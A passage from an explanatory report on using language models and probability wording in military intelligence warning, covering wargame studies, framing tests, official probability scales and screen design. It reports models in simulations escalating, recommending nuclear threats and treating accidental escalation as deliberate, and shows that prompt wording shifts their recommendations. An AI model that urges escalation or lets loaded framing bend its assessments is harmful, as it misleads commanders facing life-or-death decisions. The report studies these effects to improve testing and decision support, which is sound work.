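The software should run the model enough times to catch answers that are rare but dangerous. If a model raises the possibility of attack in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, five runs 33% of the time, and twenty runs about 1% of the time. The software should also change the order of the explanations between runs. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a state should cooperate with an arms-control agreement, Llama 4 Maverick picked the second of the two options 65% of the time, whichever option that was.

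### Asking several models

State A can also ask models from different companies the same question. If the answers differ, its analysts learn that the result depends on which model they use. Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences on escalation between 27 of the 28 pairs of models. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of its answers, and GLM-4.7, another Chinese model, did so in 23%.

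When the models agree, it is harder to know what State A has learned. Every model answered no at least 99% of the time when asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons. The states in these scenarios included South Africa, which did build them. The models were recommending a policy, not predicting one, but their answers show that models can be unanimous because their training gave them the same preference. If that preference carried over into their assessments, eight models could agree that a government would not do something because none of them would recommend it. Their agreement would then be no better evidence than the several reports of a descending aircraft that reached the captain of the Vincennes.

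Adding more models does not help much unless they are good. The gap between Metaculus's ten best bots and its full field of 274 suggests that it is better to choose a few systems with strong records on similar questions. Systems seldom have a record on questions about intent, which is another reason for State A to run its own tournament.

### Crisis simulations

Researchers have also had models make the decisions in simulated crises. Elbaum and Panter summarise the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues that started much of this work. In it, five models each ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. All the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear use. The worst was the only one that had not had the later stage of training in which people reward preferred answers. Those models are now several generations old, and the study matters mainly because later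 experiments reused its design.

#### The Prompt War

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which facts make a language model more likely to favour war. The model, GPT-4o-mini, played the leader of a nuclear-armed power in one of five situations, such as a pre-emptive war or a humanitarian intervention. Each description gave seven facts, each in a high or low version, which makes 128 combinations per situation and 640 descriptions in all. Chupilkin ran every description 100 times and asked for a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

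High public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by 6 to 9 points. High public support also raised the standard deviation over the 100 runs by 1.8 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 2.1. A single run is therefore least reliable in the cases where the model leaned most towards invasion.

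The effect on the spread is small, and part of it may arise because the scores sit near the bottom of the scale when victory is unlikely and support is low, which leaves them little room to vary. The effect also disappeared in the situation where the leader aids a threatened partner.

Changing the model affected the score more than changing any one fact. Chupilkin gave one of the five situations to four other models, and their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Telling Claude Sonnet 3.5 that the opportunity was "closing soon" added 19 points, but the same words made no significant difference to GPT-4o-mini in that situation. All five models date from 2024, so the specific scores are out of date.

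#### Changing the settings and the prompt

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm over such results is premature, because users can reduce escalation without technical skill. They repeated the 2024 wargame with Mistral-7B, a small open model whose limited safety training made the test hard by design. They ran each version ten times and scored the nations' actions from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear attack.

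| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Fifty-word summary of research on escalation | Not quite 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model what scholars know about escalation did little to calm the simulated leaders, while making it write down a strategy before acting calmed them considerably. This is more encouraging for someone who wants a calmer simulated leader than for someone who wants an accurate assessment. The experiment did not score how well the nations pursued their other objectives, so the calmer runs were not necessarily wiser. The lower temperature also narrowed the range of scores from roughly 1 to 12 to 1 to 5, so an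 analyst looking at those runs would see less disagreement without having any better evidence.

The instruction to think about de-escalation works by telling the model which kind of answer the user prefers. If an officer added it to a request for a warning assessment, the model might play down a real attack. An instruction to be vigilant could make it exaggerate a threat, like the KGB's order to its officers to look for war preparations. A prompt for assessments should ask for the evidence against every explanation, including the reassuring ones.

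#### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's simulation is closer to judging intent, because each model had to forecast its rival's next move. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they meant to do, then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions were on an escalation scale from 0 (a return to the starting positions) through 125 (nuclear signalling) and 450 (the first use of tactical nuclear weapons) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). The models saw only the descriptions, without the numbers.

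| Model | Average forecast error | Typical bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts 200 or more points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | Close to none | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | Expected too little escalation, by 43 points | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | Expected too much escalation, by 55 points | 51% | 8% |

The forecasts were respectably accurate on average, but some of the worst errors came when they did the most harm. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was cracking. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2, which was about to lose, threatened a strategic nuclear attack instead and won. The forecast rested on a sound record of past behaviour, as Israel's Concept did in 1973,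 and failed when the rival's situation changed.

The models also treated their rivals' accidental escalations as deliberate. On 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games, the simulation replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and informed only the side responsible. No model ever told its rival that the escalation was unintended, though the prompt invited it to consider doing so. An assessment tool should therefore be required to give "accident or local initiative" its own probability, because a model may not consider that explanation otherwise.

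The largest change in behaviour coincided with deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models without a time limit, and its typical peak escalation was 175. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and its typical peak rose to 900. The games also had different stories, so Payne cannot attribute the whole change to the deadline. The rivals were also language models, and nobody knows whether they are easier or harder to forecast than a human government.

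### Simulated leaders and analysts' assistants

One objection to this evidence is that the models were playing presidents, a role no armed force has proposed giving them, rather than doing an analyst's job. They also often had to choose from a fixed menu of actions. Payne accepts that nobody wants language models to make nuclear decisions, but argues that they are already used in decision support and could move on to assessing escalation. Jensen and colleagues add that their menu left out things a real adviser would suggest, such as asking for more information. When they offered "none of the above" in a small rerun, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation cases, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a working system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently and needs its own tests.

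Given this objection, GLM-4.7's 23% rate of nuclear recommendations does not mean that an assistant built on it would misread an adversary 23% of the time or urge escalation that often. Drinkall's 90 simulations have the same limit. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per run and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, but these figures measure which targets the models chose, not how they judged intent.

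The objection does not apply to the evidence on framing, because there the researchers compare each model with itself. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to otherwise identical escalation scenarios, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and did not change significantly for the other five models. An assistant will receive similar wording when a worried officer types the question. If loaded wording can change a recommendation, testers have good reason to check whether it also changes an estimate of intent.

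Changing the country had a larger effect. In the same situations, the average rate of nuclear recommendations across the eight models was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different doctrines. A quarter of the answers for China, for example, mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model that associates a country's name with nuclear threats may carry that association into an assessment of the country's intent, where it would act as a prior that no analyst approved or recorded.

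State A can look for such effects without knowing State B's real intentions. Its staff could give the model the same file on the missile brigade with a neutral question and with the words "the window is closing", then with and without State B's name. They would need to run each version enough times to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. If the model's probability of attack moves from 10% to 30% because of the phrasing alone, the staff should report the range and look for the sentence that caused the change. One version should include a deadline, since the officer asking the question in a real crisis will usually have one.

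## Stating probability and confidence in words or numbers

Suppose State A's software estimates a 10.3% chance that State B's missile brigade is preparing to attack. Even if the analysis is good, poor wording can mislead a commander who did not do the calculation. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a force of exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They told President John F. Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman, Baker and colleagues write in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the general who wrote the report expected readers to take "fair" as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

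Sherman Kent, who had helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* that analysts should agree on a few expressions of odds and use them consistently. In his example, a briefing officer describing an airfield in a reconnaissance photograph gives the runway's length in feet, calls the site "almost certainly" military, and adds that it is "possible" that its owners will turn it into a strategic base. "Possible" covers every probability above zero, so the listener learns almost nothing from it.

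### The official scales

American and British analysts now use something like Kent's system, in which each term stands for a band of probabilities. The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

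| US terms | US band | UK term | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
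| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The differences could confuse allies. If an American and a British analyst both put the chance of an attack at 40%, the American has to call it "unlikely" and the British analyst has to call it a "realistic possibility". The American bands share their end points, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands leave gaps, so an analyst whose estimate is 22% has to round it, and no term covers an exactly even chance.

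Both scales are still current in late 2026. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community website, the director last revised and approved the American standards in June 2023. The British government published its guidance in March 2025 and lists no update since. A standards catalogue marks the 2016 edition of NATO's own manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, as inactive, so a developer building software for an allied headquarters should take the terms from the edition in force there.

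Both governments also ask analysts to state their analytic confidence, meaning how sound the basis for the probability is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. A hurried reader could otherwise take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is extremely unlikely, when the writer meant only that the evidence for "unlikely" is good.

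Analysts do not always use the scales. In January 2017 American intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election that included a seven-step probability scale. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that none of the scale's terms appears in the key judgements, which give only "high" or "moderate" confidence. A former analyst, who proposes four bands instead of seven, writes in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the American scale. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that publishing a scale may have little effect on what commanders read.

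Software could apply a scale more consistently by storing the number, printing the official term for it, and flagging words such as "may" and "possible" in a draft. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* recommends that the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office maintains the yardstick, write guidance on stating uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, including standard terms.

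### How differently readers take the same words

Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested how analysts understand the official terms. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points, fitted each of eight phrases. The figure that best fitted "unlikely" averaged 31%, but with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so two analysts on the same training course could mean very different things by the word.

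The results were worst at the ends of the scale. "Remote chance" averaged 23%, although the American band for it stops at 5%. "Very unlikely" averaged slightly less, at 19%. A few very high answers may have pulled up these averages. "Very likely" and "almost certainly" both averaged about 83%, so the two terms meant the same thing to these analysts.

Ho and colleagues then compared the scales with the readings of 27 British analysts. Only 53% of the readings fell inside the American bands, which ODNI still uses, and 56% fell inside an older British scale. A third scale, which the researchers had built from the Canadians' answers, included 79%. Part of its advantage came from its wider bands at the extremes, which take in more readings. When the researchers left out "remote chance" and "almost certainly", the American scale also did well. Warning analysts can't leave out the extremes, though,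 because the probability of a surprise attack is usually low.

Giving readers the official definitions may not help much. In a separate study, Ho and colleagues used responses from members of the public in Britain and Australia who had read sentences from the UN climate panel's reports with the panel's table of definitions available. Only 27% of the British interpretations and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the panel's bands. The respondents were not professional analysts, but they had the table, which a commander in a crisis may not.

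Ho and colleagues also cite research showing that people interpret probability phrases to fit the conclusions they expect or prefer. A commander who already believes that State B is bluffing may therefore take "an attack is unlikely" to mean a lower probability than a commander who fears an attack would.

Errors can accumulate when analysts work from one another's reports, as Dhami (2018) warns. If State A's software calculates 10% and prints "very unlikely", an analyst elsewhere who interprets the phrase as the Canadians did will read it as 19%. An analyst who then uses 19% as the prior for a new calculation starts from nearly double the original estimate, without any new evidence. Reporting the number along with the words would prevent this.

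### What rounding to words costs

Even if every reader understood the official terms, some information would be lost. For example, "very unlikely" covers both 6% and 19%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015, in which 1,832 volunteers answered 380 questions about world events with percentages. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a wider band and recalculated the Brier scores, which measure forecasting error (lower is better).

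| Bands that replaced the percentages | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands, like "we judge" and its opposite | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases in error look large partly because their errors were small to begin with, and a few questions pushed up the averages. On the typical question, ODNI's bands raised their error by 1.7%. The seven official terms therefore reduce most forecasters' accuracy very little, provided that readers take each term to mean the midpoint of its band. The readers Ho and colleagues studied often did not, so most of the loss of accuracy probably comes from differing interpretations rather than from the width of the bands.

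Rounding probabilities to three bands loses accuracy, which is a reason not to use a confidence level in place of a probability. It is also a reason not to use the former analyst's four bands, which would probably lose an amount between the figures for three and seven. The writer's argument that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points is partly right. Most of the volunteers gained little from precision finer than seven bands, but the best forecasters did benefit.

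The average also hides the cases that matter most in warning. Replacing 6% with 12.5%, the midpoint of "very unlikely", hardly changes a Brier score, but it more than doubles the stated risk for a commander deciding whether to move missile batteries. The tournament covered public events rather than hidden intentions, and its forecasts came an average of 76 days before the questions closed.

### What numbers do to the people who read them

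Officials have long distrusted percentages. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, tried them in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA article. By 2015 the agency was telling its analysts that it did not condone them. The usual argument is that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, so leaders will act on it too readily. The British government uses words for a similar reason, since most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data and readers might see too much precision in a percentage.

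In a 2017 paper, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested predictions based on this worry on 407 students at two American military colleges. Most were officers of about colonel rank, and the rest were civilian officials and foreign officers. In one scenario, the Islamic State holds three American aid workers, and analysts think it "likely" that they are in a certain compound in Syria. If they are, special forces are "very likely" to rescue them alive, and there is an "even chance" that American soldiers will be killed or wounded. Other participants read the same scenario with 65%, 80% and 50% in place of the words. Everyone then rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

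Among 199 participants at Air University, the US Air Force's college, those who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to act and more willing to wait than those who read them as words. If numbers created false assurance, we would expect the opposite. Average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Both differences are large for a change of format alone, and chance is very unlikely to explain them.

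The result from the National War College was weaker. The 208 participants there read three stories, about the hostages, a drone strike and aid to another country's forces, each in a pessimistic, neutral or optimistic version. Overall, numbers lowered support for acting by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. For the neutral hostage story, which Air University also used, the drop was 0.92, close to the 0.81 found there. None of the other eight combinations of story and version showed a significant effect. Their effects ranged from a drop of 0.55 to a rise of 0.23, but with only about 35 people reading each format of each version, the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

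Numbers also lowered support for acting by 0.45 points among 1,458 members of the public who read the same stories. The safest reading is that numbers do not push officials towards action, and that in some situations they make officials more cautious. Nobody yet knows why, but confusion is an unlikely explanation, because participants given numbers rated their own grasp of the uncertainty slightly higher than those given words. The reason may be that readers can multiply numbers. A reader given 65% and 80% can work out that the rescue has only a 52% chance of success, while "likely" and "very likely" can't be multiplied and together make success sound more probable than it is.

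### What numbers do to the people who estimate

The second experiment found a drawback. The 208 officials at the National War College and 1,561 members of the public estimated the chances that 35 statements were true. Most were factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and a few were forecasts, such as whether Syria's President Bashar al-Assad would be dead or gone within six months. Half the participants answered in percentages and half chose from seven verbal terms.

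The officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words. Their estimates were also more extreme, averaging 26 points away from 50% compared with 19 for the other group, and this excess certainty accounted for the gap in accuracy. A person who is nearly sure of something may write 95%, but may choose "very likely" from a list of seven terms, which leaves more room for error.

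The size of the gap depends on how the researchers scored the words, because nobody knows what number a participant meant by "remote". Two other scoring methods reduced the gap to 6% and 8%. The least accurate participants accounted for most of it. Without the worst quarter, the gap among officials fell to 5%, and among the better half there was no significant difference. Training may therefore remove much of the problem. Friedman later studied overconfidence among officials in more detail.

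Commanders read probabilities in decision-support software, and analysts enter them. A commander who reads "10%" is in the same position as the participants who read about the hostages. An analyst who enters a 0.8 chance that an attacking brigade will go silent is making an estimate, and so risks overconfidence. To reduce that risk, the software could ask for a range, or let the analyst pick a term, which it would then convert to a number. The experiment tested neither remedy, but both would have a moderating effect similar to that of the seven terms.

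### Three parts of confidence

A probability doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. An analyst who has studied a close election in detail and one who knows nothing about it might both give a candidate a 50% chance. Official reports add a confidence level to convey the difference, but the meaning of that level can be unclear. In 2002 American agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, lists this estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Readers could not tell whether "high confidence" meant that the analysts thought the judgement 90% likely to be true, or perhaps 60% likely with most analysts agreeing.

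Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that the word covers three separate things:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the estimate depends on facts about this case rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand. A doctor who calls a disease unlikely because it is rare has less reliable evidence than one who has run the tests.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely sensible people could differ about the probability. Climate scientists with good data can still disagree because they use different models.
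- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the estimate could change with more study in the time available. The chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is highly speculative, but another month of analysis would hardly change it.

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how analysts could calculate each part, so software could too. For State B's brigade, State A can test reliability by starting with equal chances of an exercise, a defensive dispersal and an attack. The two indicators then give a 63% chance of attack instead of 10%. The 10% estimate therefore comes more from the prior than from the evidence, so its reliability is low. The software finds the range of reasonable opinion, 1% to 37%, by repeating the calculation with the priors that different analysts defend.

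Responsiveness depends on what State A could learn before it has to decide. Suppose a satellite will pass over the warhead store tonight, and State A has a 0.02 chance of seeing warheads leave if the brigade is on exercise, 0.4 if it is dispersing and 0.8 if it is preparing to attack. These figures, like the others in the example, are invented. Waiting one night could change the estimate a great deal, raising the probability of attack to 28% if State A sees warheads leaving or lowering it to 3% if it sees none.

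#### The Syrian reactor and Abbottabad

In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a building at al-Kibar in Syria that analysts believed was a nuclear reactor. Hayden later wrote that they were virtually certain it belonged to a weapons programme, but could not find the programme's other parts, such as a plant to reprocess the fuel. He therefore reported low confidence that it was part of one. Bush replied that his policy on pre-emptive strikes required an imminent threat, and declined to attack. There was also little harm in waiting, because analysts thought the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb. Israel destroyed it later that year.

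Four years later, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell said that the counterterrorism officers had had recent successes, while he had seen circumstantial evidence about Iraq's weapons turn out to be wrong. Obama had asked for more intelligence in autumn 2010, but by the following spring the agencies had run out of useful ways to collect it, and each week of delay gave the occupants more time to notice the surveillance or leave. Obama ordered the raid.

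Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts were more certain about al-Kibar than about Abbottabad, agreed more closely and had better evidence, yet Bush waited while Obama acted. Responsiveness to new information explains the difference best. But Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe al-Kibar as a case where analysts lacked reliable evidence. Both statements can be true if analysts had good evidence that the building was a reactor but poor evidence that it was part of a weapons programme. A confidence level therefore needs to be attached to a specific claim. The accounts of these decisions come largely from the memoirs of Hayden and Morell, who had reputations to protect.

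#### The experiment with 223 officials

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use all three parts when given them. In August 2016, 223 officers and civilian officials at the National War College read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each story gave one of two probabilities 15 points apart, such as 60% or 75%. It also described the evidence as slight or plentiful, the analysts' disagreement as minimal or significant, and the estimate as likely or unlikely to change with further study. The researchers varied all four at random.

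Each of the four factors affected at least two of the officials' ratings. Support for acting rose when the probability was more favourable, when analysts disagreed less, and when new information was unlikely to change their view. More reliable evidence also seemed to raise support, but that effect was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

The officials' support for waiting shows how they combined the parts.

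| Average support for waiting, from 1 to 7 | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When more study could change the estimate, the officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. When it could not, they were much more willing to act if the analysts agreed. This is sensible reasoning, and a single label such as "moderate confidence" would not have given them the information it requires. They were still inclined to wait when analysts disagreed but had little more to learn, which is harder to defend because delay would not have resolved the disagreement.

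The experiment had no deadline, no adversary and no consequences, so it can't show how strongly these factors would affect a real decision. It does show that officials understand the three parts without special instruction. Analysts may find them just as easy to produce. In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated all three parts of their confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns from question to question, so they were not answering at random.

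### State B's brigade, written four ways

**"Preparation to attack is very unlikely."** "Very unlikely" is the American term for 10.3%, and the British term is "highly unlikely". The sentence is quick to read and follows the official scale. But readers can't tell whether it means 5% or 20%, and many will take it to mean something outside that range. The wording would also stay the same if the probability rose from 6% to 19% overnight.

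The statement "There is a 10% chance that the brigade is preparing to attack" gives every reader the same figure, which they can compare with yesterday's and check later against other forecasts. But it would read the same if the 10% came from 500 similar movements, 50 of which ended in attacks. It also doesn't show that another analyst, with a different view of how often State B uses exercises as cover, would calculate 1% or 37% from the same two events. Writing 10.3% would be worse, because the decimal implies more accuracy than the priors can support.

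**"The chance that the brigade is preparing to attack is between 1% and 37%."** The commander now sees how uncertain the estimate is. The range crosses three of the American bands, so no single official term fits it. But the sentence leaves out the figure the analysts think most likely, and a reader may assume it is the midpoint, 19%. It also leaves out why the range is wide and whether waiting would narrow it.

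**"The chance that the brigade is preparing to attack is about 10%, and reasonable estimates run from 1% to 37%. The evidence is weak, because the brigade's departure and silence also fit a defensive dispersal. Analysts agree on what happened but differ on how often State B would use an exercise as cover. Tonight's satellite pass could move the estimate to about 28% or about 3%."** This version contains all three parts of confidence, and it complies with ODNI's rule because it avoids confidence levels such as "low confidence". Its main drawback is that it takes about 25 seconds to read. It also gives the commander several considerations without a rule for weighing them.

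All four versions leave out the probabilities of the other explanations. The assessment should give the 51% for defensive dispersal next to the probability of attack.

Analysts can still use the official term with the number, as in "very unlikely (about 10%)". Ho and colleagues recommend combining the two, since some readers prefer words and others numbers. For an urgent warning, the term, the central estimate and the range are probably enough, with the rest available to anyone with time to read it.

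### Whether numbers feign rigour

The experiments are evidence against the claim that numbers give leaders false assurance, but they do not rule it out. In both versions of the hostage story, analysts stressed that their judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, so readers who saw the 65% figure also saw a warning about it. A figure on a screen may have no such warning. Commanders may also consider a machine more objective than an analyst, and the experiments did not test numbers produced by software.

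More caution is not always better. In the hostage story, waiting was the cautious choice and carried a modest risk, but if State B is preparing to attack, waiting for more information could mean losing aircraft on the ground. A format that makes officials slower to approve a raid could also make them slower to disperse their own forces when a warning is correct. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey with a warning of attack and a defensive precaution as the proposed action.

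The objection also overlooks that words can convey false rigour. "High confidence" in the 2002 Iraq estimate sounded authoritative, but readers couldn't check what it meant. State A's staff can find out whether a system's percentages are wrong by comparing them with results, which they can't do with a phrase like "a fair chance".

Numbers sometimes seem more rigorous than they are, as critics fear. Showing an uncalibrated threat score, such as the 0.67 for a drone near a substation, as a percentage would make it look like a probability. Labelling it as a score, or withholding it until someone has calibrated it, would fix this. Replacing it with "likely" would leave the same fault but make it harder to see.

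### Whether a range lets leaders pick the end they like

A leader who wants to strike could quote the 37%, and one who wants to do nothing could quote the 1%. There is little evidence on how often this happens. In the 223-official experiment, significant disagreement among analysts reduced support for acting, so officials did not simply treat disagreement as permission. But the scenario described the disagreement in words, without top or bottom figures, and an average can hide support rising among some officials while it falls among others.

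Obama heard estimates of both 60% and 95% that bin Laden was in Abbottabad, and used the gap to find out why his advisers disagreed. But in 2002, when the State Department disputed the claim that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to build uranium centrifuges, the Bush administration acted on the majority view among intelligence agencies without conclusively rebutting the dissent. Leaders can evidently ignore the end of a range they dislike, though nothing suggests that a single figure would have restrained the administration more.

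Leaders can interpret a vague phrase to suit themselves more easily than a range. "A fair chance" let Kennedy assume whatever probability he preferred, without anyone noticing. A leader given a printed range can still cite only the 37%, but colleagues can see that the range also includes 1%.

Analysts can make that choice harder to abuse by stating the assumption behind each end of the range. The 37% figure holds only if State B uses one exercise in twenty as cover for an attack, and the 1% figure only if it does so one time in a thousand. A minister who prefers 37% has to defend the one-in-twenty assumption, which analysts can check against the record of State B's past exercises. Analysts can also offer a central figure of about 10% as a starting point, and anyone who departs from it has to explain why.

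Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively. They could ask officials for their initial view of a crisis, give them the estimate as a single figure, a range alone or a range with its assumptions, and then ask which number they would repeat to their superior. If officials who already favoured action repeated the top of the range less often when the assumptions were included, designers would have good reason to print the assumptions every time.

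## What the screen should show, and in what order

The fullest wording of State A's estimate leaves out the other explanations. A screen has room for them, so the designer has to decide what a commander sees first, what appears only after a click, and what to mark in colour. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but nearly always on other tasks, such as telling friendly soldiers from enemies, flying in icing conditions or reading X-rays. One trial that the US Navy ran in the 1990s used a task much closer to judging intent.

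### One explanation or several

Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes a targeting screen on which software marks one building with a bright box while the aircraft overhead have minutes of fuel left. The commander still decides, but only about that building. Talbert argues this point but doesn't test it. A warning screen could narrow a commander's view in the same way. If the screen showed only the likeliest explanation for the brigade's behaviour, State A's commander would see "defensive dispersal" and nothing about a 10% chance of attack. If it showed only an alarm, the commander would not learn that a dispersal is five times as likely as an attack.

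There is some reason for targeting software to show a single answer first. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. That reason doesn't apply to a warning staff, which gains nothing from issuing many warnings.

Showing people a second answer can make them reject good advice as well as bad. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people received an AI recommendation, in some conditions with a second opinion beside it. People who always saw both followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also when it was right, whether the second opinion came from a person or another model. When people could choose whether to ask for a colleague's opinion, some of them avoided the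 bad advice without rejecting the good. The second opinions had no probabilities attached, whereas State A's screen would give one for each explanation, so people may reject less good advice there. The results still support showing a short list of three explanations, with the other four behind a click.

It seems better to list the explanations in a fixed order than to sort them by probability. Preparation to attack would come first, with defensive dispersal directly below it, since those two are the easiest to confuse. If the software sorted by probability, preparation to attack would sit at the bottom throughout, while exercise and dispersal would swap places on the night the brigade went silent. With a fixed order, a commander who checks the screen every morning knows where to find each explanation, and only the numbers change. Nobody has tested this on warning staff.

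### Colours and symbols

American and NATO map symbols use colour to show allegiance, with friendly units in blue, neutral ones in green, unknown ones in yellow, and both hostile and suspected hostile ones in red. Under the standard definitions, staff may call a contact suspect or hostile because of its behaviour, origin or nationality, so red has to cover both who a unit is and what it seems to be about to do. If the two states are already rivals, State B's brigade is red on State A's map even while its crews are asleep in their barracks, so turning it red can't serve as a warning.

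Automatic labelling narrows the choice further, because software that labels intent can assign only the explanations on its list. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar limit in vision software, which classifies an object only if its type is in the software's digital library.

*Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task* (Finger and Bisantz, 2002) tested radar symbols that looked degraded, or like a blend of friend and enemy, when a contact's identity was in doubt. People could put the blurred symbols in the right order without instruction. In a second study, people had to decide whether contacts were friendly or hostile, and those who saw only blurred symbols did as well as those who also saw numerical probabilities, and better on some measures. That is encouraging for crowded maps that leave no time to read numbers. But the experiment is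 old and tested only identity, with two possible answers, and a blend of three or four explanations might be unreadable.

Dots are another way to draw a probability. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, asked people to decide when to leave for a bus and paid them according to the result. Some saw one predicted arrival time, and others saw 50 dots along a timeline, each standing for an equally likely arrival. People with the dots earned 97% of what a perfect decision-maker would have earned, five percentage points more than people with the single time. Warning officers don't face the same choice again and again as bus passengers do. Still, 50 dots with five marked "preparation to attack" may be harder to overlook than "10%".

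The most practical rule is to use colour only for allegiance and to show intent in a small bar beside the symbol. The software should also show who applied each label and the evidence for it. The F-14 label on the Vincennes's large screen had no evidence attached.

The large screens did not show some of what the crew needed. Admiral Crowe noted in his review that, to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the difference in his head during a fight. A line showing the last two minutes of altitude would have contradicted the reports of a descent. The equivalent for State B is a line showing how the estimate has changed since the brigade left its garrison, with a mark at each event that changed it.

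### How reliable the aid is

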